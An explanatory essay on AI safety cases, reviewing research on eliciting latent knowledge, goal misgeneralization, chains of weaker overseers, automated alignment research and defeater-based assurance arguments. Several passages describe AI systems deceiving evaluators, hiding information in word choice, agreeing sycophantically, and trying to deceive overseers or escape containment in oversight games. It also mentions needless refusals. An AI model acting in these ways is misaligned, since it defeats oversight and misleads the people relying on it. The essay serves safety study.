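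The worst case may be too hard to solve. In machine learning, for example, if future data can be completely unrelated to past data, no program can predict it. Christiano accepted that the task might be impossible, and guessed that there was a 25–50% chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story. He thought that even a failed attempt would probably identify some simple situations in which misalignment is very hard to avoid.

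Researchers could also add an assumption that rules out the counterexample. One commenter thought the field was too reluctant to do this. The commenter's own work assumes that a predictor is very unlikely to wrongly predict that an AI system's safeguards will remain intact after actions that would remove them. Simulations and experiments could show whether this assumption is realistic.

Christiano adds assumptions, but usually after running out of other ideas, and tries to be precise about them. Some assumptions concede more than others. Assuming that training always finds the direct translator assumes the conclusion, while assuming that the predictor has fewer than a trillion parameters only narrows the claim, and anyone with access to the predictor can check whether the assumption holds.

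### What has happened since 2021?

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ELK proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome all the counterexamples the organisers had listed so far, and they then described new ones.

Sam Marks won a prize for proposing that training could penalise sudden changes in the reporter's answers. Suppose a thief puts up the screen in one second, then tries again in half a second, then a quarter, until the tenth attempt is too fast for the camera to catch. The direct translator gives much the same answer for the ninth and tenth attempts, but the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". However, the predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, in which adding the word "not" is a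 tiny change that reverses the meaning. An honest reporter's answers would then change suddenly too.

Many entrants suggested rewarding the reporter for answers that help a second AI system with some task. A dishonest reporter could cheat by hiding useful information in its choice of words. The organisers thought this would almost always be possible, so proposals with this weakness received only an honourable mention, while proposals that prevented it could win a prize. To break the latter, the organisers had to make what they called a substantive extra assumption, that the reporter could hide information in invented details nobody could check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the Moon. A builder makes progress by forcing the breaker to assume more, even if the proposal still fails in the worst case.

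Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the basic SmartVault argument into theorems. In their model, an evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, every sufficiently capable system will end up simulating the evaluator. If the evaluator would make mistakes only outside training, training may still produce a simulator, provided that the training process does not favor some systems over others that perform equally well. The model makes the problem easier by assuming that people and the AI system describe the world with the same variables.

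The result for error-free training rules out only a guarantee of honesty, which is a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests. It also assumes that training is indifferent, whereas real neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first. Whether this tendency helps honesty depends on which reporter is simpler. Friedl and colleagues suggest that developers could use information about a system's internal workings as feedback, which the theorem doesn't cover. The Alignment Research Center now works on explaining how neural networks produce their outputs.

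Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried to make training favour honest answers by telling the model how reliable its evaluator was. They showed a small language model one-digit addition problems with a user's answer and asked whether the answer was correct. The model often earned a reward for agreeing with a wrong answer. A label in each prompt showed how easily the evaluator could be swayed. After training, the researchers used a label the model had never seen, for an evaluator who could not be swayed. The model then agreed with wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels.

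This was much easier than the SmartVault problem. People can check one-digit sums, and the stricter labels used in training already rewarded the model more for correcting a wrong answer than for agreeing with it. Even so, only six of the nine training runs worked well. The runs differed only in their random seed, so a developer who trained the model once would have had about a one in three chance of getting a version that still often agreed with wrong answers.

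## What has failed in experiments run under favourable conditions?

In the SmartVault game, the breaker could declare every label correct, but experimenters have to create favourable conditions themselves. In doing so, they may make a task harder in one respect while making it easier in another. How much a failed experiment counts against a safety claim therefore depends on which conditions really helped the claim.

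### A correct reward and the wrong goal

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and learns to favour those that earn a reward. Even if the reward is correct, the trained agent may pursue the wrong goal. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it earned a reward for reaching a coin. The coin was at the far end of every training level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

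The reward was correct throughout, but in training, reaching the coin and reaching the end always earned the same reward, so the reward did not favour either goal. Training likewise did not favour the direct translator over the human simulator.

Rohin Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found similar failures in other systems. For example, they prompted a language model with worked examples in which it asked for the values of two unknown variables before doing a calculation. When they gave it a calculation with no unknowns, it still asked a needless question before answering.

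These experiments used a best-case reward but not best-case training data. The researchers deliberately put the coin in the same place every time, which hid the difference between the two goals. When they moved it in a few per cent of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often. The result refutes the claim that a correct reward is enough whatever situations the agent trains on, but leaves open whether a correct reward and sufficiently varied training would be enough.

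Suppose the coin is somewhere unusual in only one training level in 10,000. An agent that ignores the coin then loses at most 0.01% of its average reward, and training may never correct such a small error. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that training for the highest average reward can leave the wrong goal in place for this reason. They also studied training that minimises an agent's worst regret across levels, where regret is the gap between the best reward possible in a level and the reward the agent earned. A single badly handled level then matters a great deal, and they proved that the wrong goal can't survive if this training comes close enough to its objective. In their experiments in simple grid worlds, existing methods of this kind were more robust than training for average reward, but didn't always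 come close enough to that objective.

### How far can a chain of overseers reach?

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let weaker supervisors judge the work of stronger AI systems. In one plan, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger model. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) estimated how often such a chain would succeed.

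In one study, language models played four games in which an overseer faces an opponent that tries to deceive it or escape its control. In Mafia, a party game, players try to identify a hidden culprit. In Debate, a judge hears two models argue for opposite answers. The other two involve finding hidden flaws in software and, in a role-played story, keeping an AI system contained.

The researchers gave the players Elo ratings, a system from chess that converts a difference in ratings into a probability of winning. An overseer rated G beats an opponent rated H with probability 1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400)). Equally rated players each win half the time, and an overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time. Each model had a separate rating for each role in each game. The researchers then fitted lines to show how these ratings rose with a model's general rating on Chatbot Arena,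 a public leaderboard.

Suppose an overseer is evenly matched in a game with an opponent whose general rating is 400 points higher, and that each extra point of general rating adds one point of skill in either role. In a single step, the overseer wins 50% of the time. If the developer adds a model halfway between them, the overseer in each step has a 200-point advantage and wins about 76% of the time, so both steps succeed 58% of the time. With three steps, the overall success rate falls to 56% because there is another step that can fail.

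Engels and colleagues tried between one and 20 steps of oversight and used the best number for each game. With a gap of 400 points in general rating between the first overseer and the final opponent, the chain of overseers succeeded 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the software game and 9.4% in the role-play. The Debate result is close to the 50% that a judge would get by tossing a coin.

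Several assumptions favoured the overseers. The developer always picks the best number of steps, and a model beaten in one game can be trusted as the overseer in the next. The opponents were ordinary models following a prompt, with no special training in deception.

Other assumptions favoured the opponents. Every model in the chain tries to defeat its overseer, though in reality some might not, and the overseers had no special training. The researchers also assumed that skill never levels off as general ability rises. This favours the role that gains more from general ability, which was the overseer in three of the games and the opponent in the software game.

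The fitted lines are another source of doubt, because the models in the study spanned only 274 points of general rating and any estimate for a gap of 400 extends the lines beyond the data.

The conditions were mixed, so we can't infer that real oversight would do at least as badly. The study still weakens the claim that adding intermediate overseers makes these four simple methods reliable against much stronger opponents. The shortfall is so large that a claim of 99% reliability could be true only if the estimates were badly wrong. Engels and colleagues suggest that more realistic games could yield an estimate of the probability that powerful AI escapes human control. That estimate would also have to include the probability that the AI tries to escape.

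An earlier study also gives reason to doubt that debate helps weak judges much. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared judges who watched a debate with judges who just answered the question, using nine sets of questions. In some sets, only the debaters could read an article that contained the answer. Debate helped the judge in those sets, though less than reading the article would have. When judge and debaters had the same information, debate had little or no advantage.

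The conditions favoured debate in one way, since each question had only two possible answers and one was right. But nobody had trained the models to debate or to judge debates, and the theoretical guarantees for debate apply only to debaters that have finished such training. The result therefore counts against using debate with untrained models. Kenton and colleagues remained optimistic about debate as a training method, partly because stronger debaters made the judges more accurate.

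### Easy questions, asked again and again

Some safety arguments rely on one AI system to check another's work. A developer might assume that a model that can do advanced mathematics won't make elementary mistakes as a checker. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

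The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as names or layout but need the same skill. The researchers asked every model each question six times. They used the results to estimate how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row.

The five best models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try. They averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

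Some drop is inevitable when a model has to be right 16 times. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been independent, its single-try accuracy of 97.8% would have made it right all 16 times on only about 70% of families. It did much better because its errors were concentrated on the same few questions. For the same reason, allowing four tries raised the chance of at least one correct answer only to 97.9%. A developer who used this model as a checker and ran each check four times would catch very few additional errors.

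The biggest complication is how the researchers chose the questions. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and they kept variants by a similar rule with seven models. A model that fails one easy question in 1,000 would fail about 100 out of 100,000. If testers then gave the same model an exam of only those 100 questions, it would fail nearly all of them, even though its failure rate in ordinary use was still 0.1%. The scores therefore can't be used to estimate how often models fail on everyday questions.

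The selection was less unfair to most of the models in the final test, since 16 of the 18 were released after the researchers finished collecting questions. But these models shared many weaknesses with the older ones. If their weaknesses had been entirely different, the selection would hardly have affected them. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three questions caused few errors. This weakens the hope that a checker from a different company will catch what the first one misses.

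A counterexample to a "never" claim counts even if someone had to search for it, but the failure must be genuine. Kelly and colleagues removed 115 of the 251 families that had passed their test with people, for problems such as ambiguous questions and wrong reference answers. They later had a model review the remaining wrong answers, and it flagged only 3% as possibly correct. If they hadn't removed those families, many more of the failures might not have been genuine.

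The claim that the questions are easy for people also needs qualification. Four people tried each original question without a calculator or other tools, and the researchers kept it only if at least three got it right. On the final set, people were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models on a single try, and nearly all the human errors were slips. A person who made such slips independently 9.2% of the time would give 16 correct answers in a row only about a fifth of the time. Nobody asked people to repeat the questions or try the variants, so the study doesn't show that the models are less reliable than people.

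The conditions were favourable in that the questions were short, had definite answers and came from nobody trying to cause harm, although the models had no tools and the questions were ones that a model had already failed. The result weakens the claim that a model is dependable on easy questions if it has high accuracy on a single try or does very well on hard problems. It is weak evidence about the rate of dangerous errors, partly because the researchers counted refusals as failures. Without them, Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4% instead of 63.0% on the strict measure. A needless refusal from the health assistant would be a nuisance, not a danger.

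One part of the study resembles a relaxed problem, because the researchers could give the models more time to think. For Gemini 4 Carbon, more thinking raised the strict score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on questions about images. Misperceived images accounted for 73% of wrong answers, so a developer can't count on longer thinking to remove most of them.

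### Ten faults that automated researchers could reduce

Experiments run under favourable conditions can also succeed. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked whether AI agents could find training methods that make other models behave better. They chose ten faults, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Public tests for these faults already existed, and the agents worked on improving small open models with roughly two to seven billion parameters.

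For each fault, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would propose a method, train the model for about 30 minutes and get a score from a separate program. All five could see one another's results.

The score measured how much of the gap to perfect behaviour a method had closed. If training raised a model from 60% to 80% on a test, the method had closed half the gap. The program combined the scores from the tests for each fault with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on one test and none on another scored zero. It also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

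The agents made progress on all ten faults. In each case, their top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test they had never seen. The researchers then applied one leading method for each fault to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the improvement persisted.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But each researcher had at most eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing how it scored, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Even if all 150 methods were equally good, random variation would inflate the best score. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

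The success supports the narrow claim that agents can reduce known, measurable faults in small models. There is also some evidence for larger models. In a further experiment, agents built on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model. The trained model reached 65% on a behavioural audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

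### Choosing between proposals without a score

Much safety research has no score to aim for, so someone has to decide which projects are worth doing before anyone knows how they will turn out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could do this by showing them 92 pairs of research proposals and asking which one an experienced researcher had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other experienced researchers.

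The test was very generous in one respect, because it used unusually clear-cut pairs of proposals. Ten researchers scored 135 AI-written proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, they agreed only 53% of the time. The benchmark included two proposals as a pair only if a researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. Models could reason for as long as their settings allowed and were given the researchers' guidelines.

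The test's conditions were less favourable when it came to information. A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* doubted that either side had enough resources to reach a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to assess 15 proposals, or about six minutes each, followed by an hour of discussion. Their labels also record which project they preferred, which may not be the one that would have taught them more. The 77% is an estimate, because for many pairs no other researcher had scored both proposals. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

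Showing the models the question each proposal answered seems to have lowered their accuracy, even though the extra information looks helpful. One such question was how to anticipate attacks that nobody has tested for. The models saw these questions in half of the runs, and they often dwelt on how well a proposal answered its question, although the guidelines told them not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the questions, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. This is a small violation of monotonicity, though the gain amounts to only about three pairs.

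Fable 5's overall score also combines two very different results. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about four of the other 18. Baig and colleagues think future models could match human researchers, which seems plausible if the main obstacle is a tendency to focus too much on the question.

Fable 5 may also have been lucky. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points. If all 19 models in the study had guessed independently, there would be a roughly even chance that at least one would score 60%. Against this, Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort, and rose by the same amount when it had to rate proposals one at a time. Other kinds of help had mixed effects. Adding examples of researchers' judgements to the guidelines raised Kimi K3's score from 59% to 66%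 but lowered Claude Opus 5's from 51% to 41%.

Being good at other tasks doesn't seem to give a model this kind of judgement. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, but Baig and colleagues found that both scored near chance on the proposals.

These results weaken the claim that current models can replace experienced researchers in choosing which safety projects to pursue. They don't show that models are bad at research, because Claude Opus 4.8, which did no better than chance at judging proposals, was also the model used in the successful automated researchers.

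### Why the success stops at faults people can measure

The automated researchers didn't need to judge proposals well, because they could try 150 methods and keep the one with the best score. Chen and colleagues found that starting an agent from a human researcher's idea made no difference to the results.

Suppose a model has a fault that nobody can test for, and that five of 150 candidate methods would fix it. With a reliable test, the agents could find one of the five. Without one, a method chosen at random has a 3.3% chance of working. If a judge approved 60% of the good methods and 40% of the bad ones, choosing at random from those it approved would raise the chance only to 4.9%, because it would approve 58 bad methods and three good ones.

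The agents also wouldn't detect their own failure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes failing to find a solution, which people would notice, from producing convincing research with serious errors that nobody catches. After such an error, people would wrongly believe the next AI system was safe. This could happen even if no agent was trying to sabotage the work. In the experiment on ten faults, a useless method got a low score within the hour, so this false confidence had little chance to develop.

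The agents' methods worked on tests the agents had never seen, which suggests that the agents did more than learn the tests. But each unseen test measured the same fault as the tests they had trained for. When the researchers let agents optimise for just one test, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. If progress on one test of sycophancy doesn't guarantee progress on another, there is little reason to expect such progress to fix a fault that nobody has identified.

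People can sometimes develop a way to measure a fault that lacks one. Chen and colleagues propose building tests automatically from a few examples of a newly discovered fault, and training a model to predict new faults from those of earlier models. This would let the method cover more faults, but some would still be slow to measure. If a fault appeared only after a week of continuous work, five agents would need about seven months to run 150 trials, whereas the agents had two days.

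A fix for one fault can also make another worse. When the agents worked on all ten faults together, the researchers rejected any method that significantly worsened one of them, but they could do this only for faults they measured. If training the health assistant to stop flattering patients also made it leave out warnings, and nobody tested for missing warnings, that method could still top the leaderboard.

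## How should a safety case record and answer such a failure?

When the health assistant recommends six tablets a day with the correct sheet in front of it, the company has to work out which parts of its safety case still stand. That depends on what the failure attacks. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2013), in *Eliminative Induction*, distinguish three kinds of defeater, using the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird:

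- A rebutting defeater is a counterexample to the claim. Tweety is a penguin and can't fly.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence. Tweety is actually a bat.
- An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the step from the evidence to the claim. Tweety's species can fly, but Tweety is still too young.

Only the penguin shows that the claim is false. If Tweety is a bat, the argument fails, but its conclusion is still true because bats can fly.

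The six-tablet answer rebuts the claim that the assistant never gives dangerous advice. An out-of-date marking sheet would undermine the test results. If the assistant had passed and the company had offered the pass as proof of safety in ordinary use, a reviewer could have undercut that argument by pointing out that patients ask vaguer questions than the testers did.

### Does confidence grow as doubts disappear?

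Goodenough and colleagues propose that developers list the reasons to doubt a claim and remove them one by one, an approach now known as eliminative argumentation. In their view, a passed test supports the claim only if someone can name a doubt that it removes.

Their example is the claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. Experts reviewed the design and found no ambiguities, and logs from user trials showed no errors. The researchers list six doubts about this evidence, including that the experts may have reviewed an old design and that there may have been too few trials. The developer has removed four of these doubts, leaving the possibilities that the users were unusual and that they used the keypad in unusual conditions. Passing a best-case test leaves the same two doubts.

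Goodenough and colleagues write the resulting confidence as 4|6, or "four out of six", and warn that it is neither a fraction nor a probability. They care mostly about the two remaining doubts. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that the method does not define how much confidence should rise when a doubt is removed. A developer could also improve the count by splitting one easily resolved doubt into ten.

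*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox et al., 2025) leaves open whether removing a doubt should raise confidence or only restore the confidence people had before they thought of the doubt. The answer seems to depend on whether they had already allowed for it. Suppose reviewers think there is a 70% chance that the health assistant is safe, a 10% chance that its only fault is software that cuts off the reference sheets, and a 20% chance of some other fault. If engineers prove that the software never cuts off sheets, the chance that the assistant is safe rises to 78%. But if the reviewers had started at 78% because they had never thought of this fault, thinking of it would lower their confidence to 70%, and the proof would only bring it back to 78%.

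### Assurance 2.0

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) keeps the traditional positive argument that a system is safe, but requires developers to search actively for defeaters. It also calls for each step of the argument to be deductive where possible, so that a claim must be true if the claims below it are true. A developer who argues that a system is safe because it handles each of five hazards therefore needs evidence that there are no other hazards.

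Evidence must also distinguish between a claim and its negation. "The system passed N tests" doesn't do this, because almost any system will eventually pass N tests if nobody counts the failures along the way. Bloomfield and Rushby would replace it with "N successes in a row and no other failures".

One measure they describe takes the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, subtracts its probability if the claim is false, and divides by the sum of the two. The result runs from −1, for the strongest evidence against the claim, to 1, for the strongest evidence in its favour. In the earlier Bayesian example, a pass had a probability of 99% if the claim was true and 70% if it was false, so it scores 0.17. A failure had probabilities of 1% and 30%, so it scores −0.94.

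Once someone has raised a defeater, the developer can refute it, change the system or the argument to overcome it, or accept it as a residual doubt. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) adds that any claim under an uninvestigated doubt counts as "unsupported", as does every claim that depends on it. Residual doubts don't have this effect, but the developer has to justify accepting each one by its likelihood and impact.

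### Where does the failed test enter?

Suppose the company claims that at most 1% of the assistant's answers are dangerous. Its testers ask 1,000 clear questions with the right sheet attached, and pharmacists judge 50 of the answers dangerous. A small part of the safety case might then look like this:

| Part of the case | Content | Status after the test |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | At most 1% of answers in the planned use are dangerous | Unsupported |
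| Subclaim A | At most 1% are dangerous when the question is clear and the right sheet is attached | False |
| Subclaim B | At most 1% are dangerous when honest users leave out information or the right sheet is missing | Unsupported |
| Subclaim C | At most 1% are dangerous when users are hostile | Unsupported |
| Side claim | Every question in the planned use belongs to one of these groups | Assumed true |
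| Evidence for A | 50 dangerous answers to 1,000 questions | Present |

If subclaim A is false, the top claim is unsupported, but it could still be true. The argument was only that the top claim is true if A, B and C are all true. Concluding that the top claim is false because one of them is false would be denying the antecedent, a fallacy that Bloomfield and colleagues designed their rules to avoid. For example, if clear questions with the right sheet made up only 10% of use, and only 0.3% of the other answers were dangerous, the overall rate of dangerous answers would be about 0.8%, within the tolerance.

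A reviewer needs another premise to show that the top claim is false. Monotonicity is enough, because the failure then rebuts the claim for all less favourable conditions too. The earlier assumption that 30% of real questions are like the testers' is also enough, because it puts the overall rate of dangerous answers at 1.5% or more. With either premise, the reviewer can attach an exact defeater, Bloomfield and colleagues' term for a statement that directly negates the claim: "More than 1% of answers in the planned use are dangerous."

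An unsupported claim is enough to stop a release, since the company has to show that its product is safe. The company might be able to support the claim with a better argument, but if the claim is false, it has to change the product or the claim.

If the assistant had passed, subclaim A might have been true, but B and C would still have been unsupported. Some developers would be tempted to leave out B and C and argue directly from the test to the top claim. In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) call this kind of error a hasty inductive generalization. In their example, someone concludes from two one-minute flights that a drone's battery will last an eight-minute flight.

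### What can the company answer?

The company might first say that the test was wrong. To support this, it should have pharmacists who don't know the original marks recheck all 1,000 answers, because rechecking just the 50 failures could lower the number of dangerous answers but never raise it. Suppose the pharmacists find that 42 of the 50 were safe, which leaves eight dangerous answers, or 0.8%. If they also find six dangerous answers that the first markers missed, the rate is 1.4%, and the assistant still fails.

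The company could also narrow its claim. Suppose 200 of the questions were about children, and these led to 44 of the 50 dangerous answers. The company could restrict the assistant to questions about adults, for which the rate in the test was six in 800, or 0.75%. But with so few failures, the true rate for adults could still be as high as about 1.5%. Because the company decided to exclude children after seeing the results, it needs to run another test with new questions. It also needs evidence that the assistant will turn away questions about children, including those from parents who forget to mention that the patient is a child.

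If the company retrains the assistant instead, all its old test results, like the keypad review, may describe an earlier design. The company would have to repeat the tests for every subclaim, since training that makes the assistant better at reading sheets might make it worse at noticing missing information. The new tests also need new questions, in case the assistant has learned the answers to the old ones.

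The company could also leave the assistant unchanged and add a safeguard, such as the short program that compares each recommended dose with the limit on the sheet. Bloomfield and colleagues mention a similar response, a monitor that detects and masks hazards while the system runs. If the program blocks 47 of the 50 dangerous answers, three remain, and the upper limit on the rate is about 0.8%. This supports subclaim A for the product as a whole. It doesn't support subclaim B when the sheet is missing, because the program has nothing to compare the dose with. The company should also measure how often the program blocks safe answers, since staff may switch off a safeguard that is usually wrong.

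The company can't accept the failure as residual doubt, because 5% is five times its tolerance. It might reasonably accept a smaller problem, such as a misprint that affects one sheet in 100,000. Barrett and colleagues point out that accepting residual doubt is harder for frontier AI. For example, a developer might plan to watch for new kinds of cyberattack after release, and a reviewer might doubt that the developer would notice them in time. To accept that doubt, the developer would have to estimate the harm from attacks that nobody has yet imagined.

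### When narrowing leaves nothing to claim

Narrowing a claim can be legitimate. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a developer who is 90% confident that a system meets a demanding safety level but could become 99% confident that it meets the level below. The weaker claim may be more useful to someone who needs to be nearly certain.

However, repeatedly narrowing a claim can leave it covering little of the original use. Suppose the company limits its claim to adults after one failure, and after later failures excludes, in turn, rare medicines, patients who take more than one medicine, questions without a sheet, and questions longer than a paragraph. If each of these five restrictions removes 40% of the remaining questions, the claim covers only about 8% of the original use. If the narrowing continues as far as it can, the company claims only that the assistant is safe on questions just like the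 ones it has passed, which is a description of the test results.

Luck can also make a narrow claim look well supported. Suppose the 1,000 questions cover 20 topics, with 50 questions on each, and the assistant gives dangerous answers 5% of the time on every topic. There is still about an 80% chance that at least one topic will have no dangerous answers in the test. A company that looked for such a topic after the test would probably find one, and could then claim that the assistant was safe for, say, hay fever.

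Reviewers can ask whether they would have approved the product if the company had proposed the narrow use from the start. If the assistant handles only 8% of dosing questions, it may not be worth releasing. Reviewers should also ask what happens to the other 92%. If patients can still ask those questions, the company has narrowed only its claim, and the danger is the same as before.

### A procedure for using best-case tests

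A company can avoid many of these disputes by making some decisions before it tests anything:

1. State the claim, the tolerance and the result that will count as a failure. With a tolerance of 1% and 1,000 questions, an assistant at the limit would give about ten dangerous answers. It would give 16 or more less than 5% of the time, so the company might set the threshold at 16.
2. Label each assumption by whom it favours. Attaching the right sheet favours the claim. Counting every borderline dose as dangerous works against it, so a best-case test should leave borderline doses out. Otherwise, they might be the only reason for a failure.
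3. Run the cheap, favourable test first. Suppose it costs $5,000 and the full set of tests costs $100,000. If there is a 15.5% chance of failure, as in the earlier example, running the cheap test first saves an average of $15,500 on full tests of a product that has already failed. It is worth running first whenever its cost, as a share of the full cost, is lower than its chance of failing.
4. After a failure, check that it is real and within the claim. Then record it as a defeater, choose an answer and collect the evidence which that answer needs. If the company changes the product or the claim, it should start again from the first step.
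5. After a pass, give no credit beyond the conditions tested. In the health assistant's case, the company would mark subclaim A as supported and go on to test B and C.
6. Keep a record of every test, including any that the company stopped early, so that reviewers can see how many attempts came before a pass.

### Which doubts should come first?

A large safety case may have more defeaters than a team can investigate at once. Barrett and colleagues suggest first investigating those that threaten the logic of the argument, then those that would require the widest changes to the system or the argument. They score each of the rest by adding the probability that the defeater is correct to the gain in confidence from refuting it, then dividing the sum by the effort of investigating it. All three numbers are between 0 and 1, and a team can weight them differently.

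They try this on part of a safety case about cyberattacks. One doubt is that monitoring may miss a new kind of attack, and another is that managers under pressure may not shut the system down. With made-up values, the first doubt scores (0.75 + 0.08)/0.6 = 1.38 and the second doubt scores (0.65 + 0.03)/0.8 = 0.85, so the team should investigate the monitoring first.

Adding probability and impact can rank a trivial doubt above a serious one. Suppose two doubts take equal effort. One is 90% likely to be correct but would change confidence by only 0.01, while the other is 30% likely to be correct and would change it by 0.4. Addition gives the first doubt the higher score, whereas multiplying probability by impact would put the second far ahead. Barrett and colleagues do advise teams to check how much the ranking depends on the weights.

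Doubts that a best-case test can settle should usually come early under either formula, because the test takes little effort. If the assistant can't read a sheet, the company may have to redesign it, which would waste any work already done on lesser doubts about the old version.

The team then has to write down what it found. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for this, based on 16 criteria drawn from 46 papers. Each card records what the defeater challenges, why it matters, who found it, when and where it applies, and how the team has responded. It also has a status, such as open, mitigated or residual.

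One of their examples concerns a drone that has to detect and avoid other aircraft. Its safety case assumed that combining several sensors made detection more reliable. The card records that badly calibrated sensors can make errors together, that the drone turned away too late in two of eight test flights, and that the proposed fix won't work on every model of drone. A one-line defeater such as "unless the sensors fail" would have left out these details. Gohar and colleagues have shown that people can fill in such cards for very different systems, but have not yet tested whether the cards help reviewers.

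Engineers disagree about whether defeaters belong in the finished safety case. Bloomfield et al. quote a colleague who says that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate", but they note that evaluators may want to see how the developer dealt with doubts like their own. Their software can show or hide resolved defeaters. There is a strong case for showing a best-case failure, because a reviewer who sees only "for adults" in the final claim cannot tell that the assistant often gave dangerous answers about children.

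### Can language models find the defeaters?

In *CoDefeater*, Gohar and Lutz (2024) asked GPT-3.5, now a very old model, to find defeaters for claims about a drone battery and the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams. The model fully matched more than half of the 123 defeaters people had already written for these claims and missed only 17. It also suggested five plausible new ones for the drone, including that the drone might use extra power to avoid birds.

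The defeaters the model missed often challenged an unstated assumption. For example, one claim relied on monitoring a particular signal, and the model missed the possibility that it was the wrong signal to monitor. Newer models would probably do better, but this weakness matters for best-case tests because developers may not notice that they have assumed something favourable. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 Turbo was proficient in the rules of eliminative argumentation, but did not test it on finding defeaters in real safety cases.

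It is also hard to tell which of a model's suggestions are good. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, studied two experts' ratings of 171 AI-generated defeaters. For a car's cruise control, the experts agreed on how well the defeaters explained their reasons in only 42 of 75 cases, slightly fewer than chance would predict. They agreed more often about which part of the argument a defeater attacked.

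Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to mark the defeaters. It scored an average of 0.84 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. But they trained it on the defeaters the experts had agreed on, so the score is little evidence of whether it can settle the disputed ones.

In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four models review whole safety cases. The models found some real faults, but they also invented others and made comments too general to be useful. The researchers concluded that people still had to check the reviews.

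Barrett and colleagues used a model for a different task, estimating how likely each defeater was to be correct. They asked 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini for estimates, showed them a summary of the group's answers, and asked again, for up to five rounds. The estimates for seven of the eight defeaters in the cyberattack case were between 62% and 73%. These figures barely changed when they repeated the whole process, but copies of one model can easily share the same mistake.

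The health company can avoid some of these difficulties by testing many suggestions directly. If a model suggests that the assistant may confuse milligrams with micrograms, the testers can write 50 questions about it that afternoon, without having to agree on how good the suggestion sounds.

### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. Gohar and Lutz give the example of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people responsible for the Nimrod's safety case had assumed it was safe anyway because the type had been flying for over 30 years, in effect treating a long run of passes as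 proof.

Leveson proposes asking engineers to show that the system is unsafe. Eliminative argumentation does much the same. BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes the company's engineers recording every doubt about a system's safety, so that confirmation bias leads them to look for faults. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this bias is a natural concern, but they keep the positive argument and rely on the search for defeaters (reasons to doubt the argument) to correct it. They also suggest that a separate team could build a countercase, an argument that the system is unsafe. That team would have an easier task because it would need only one strong defeater.

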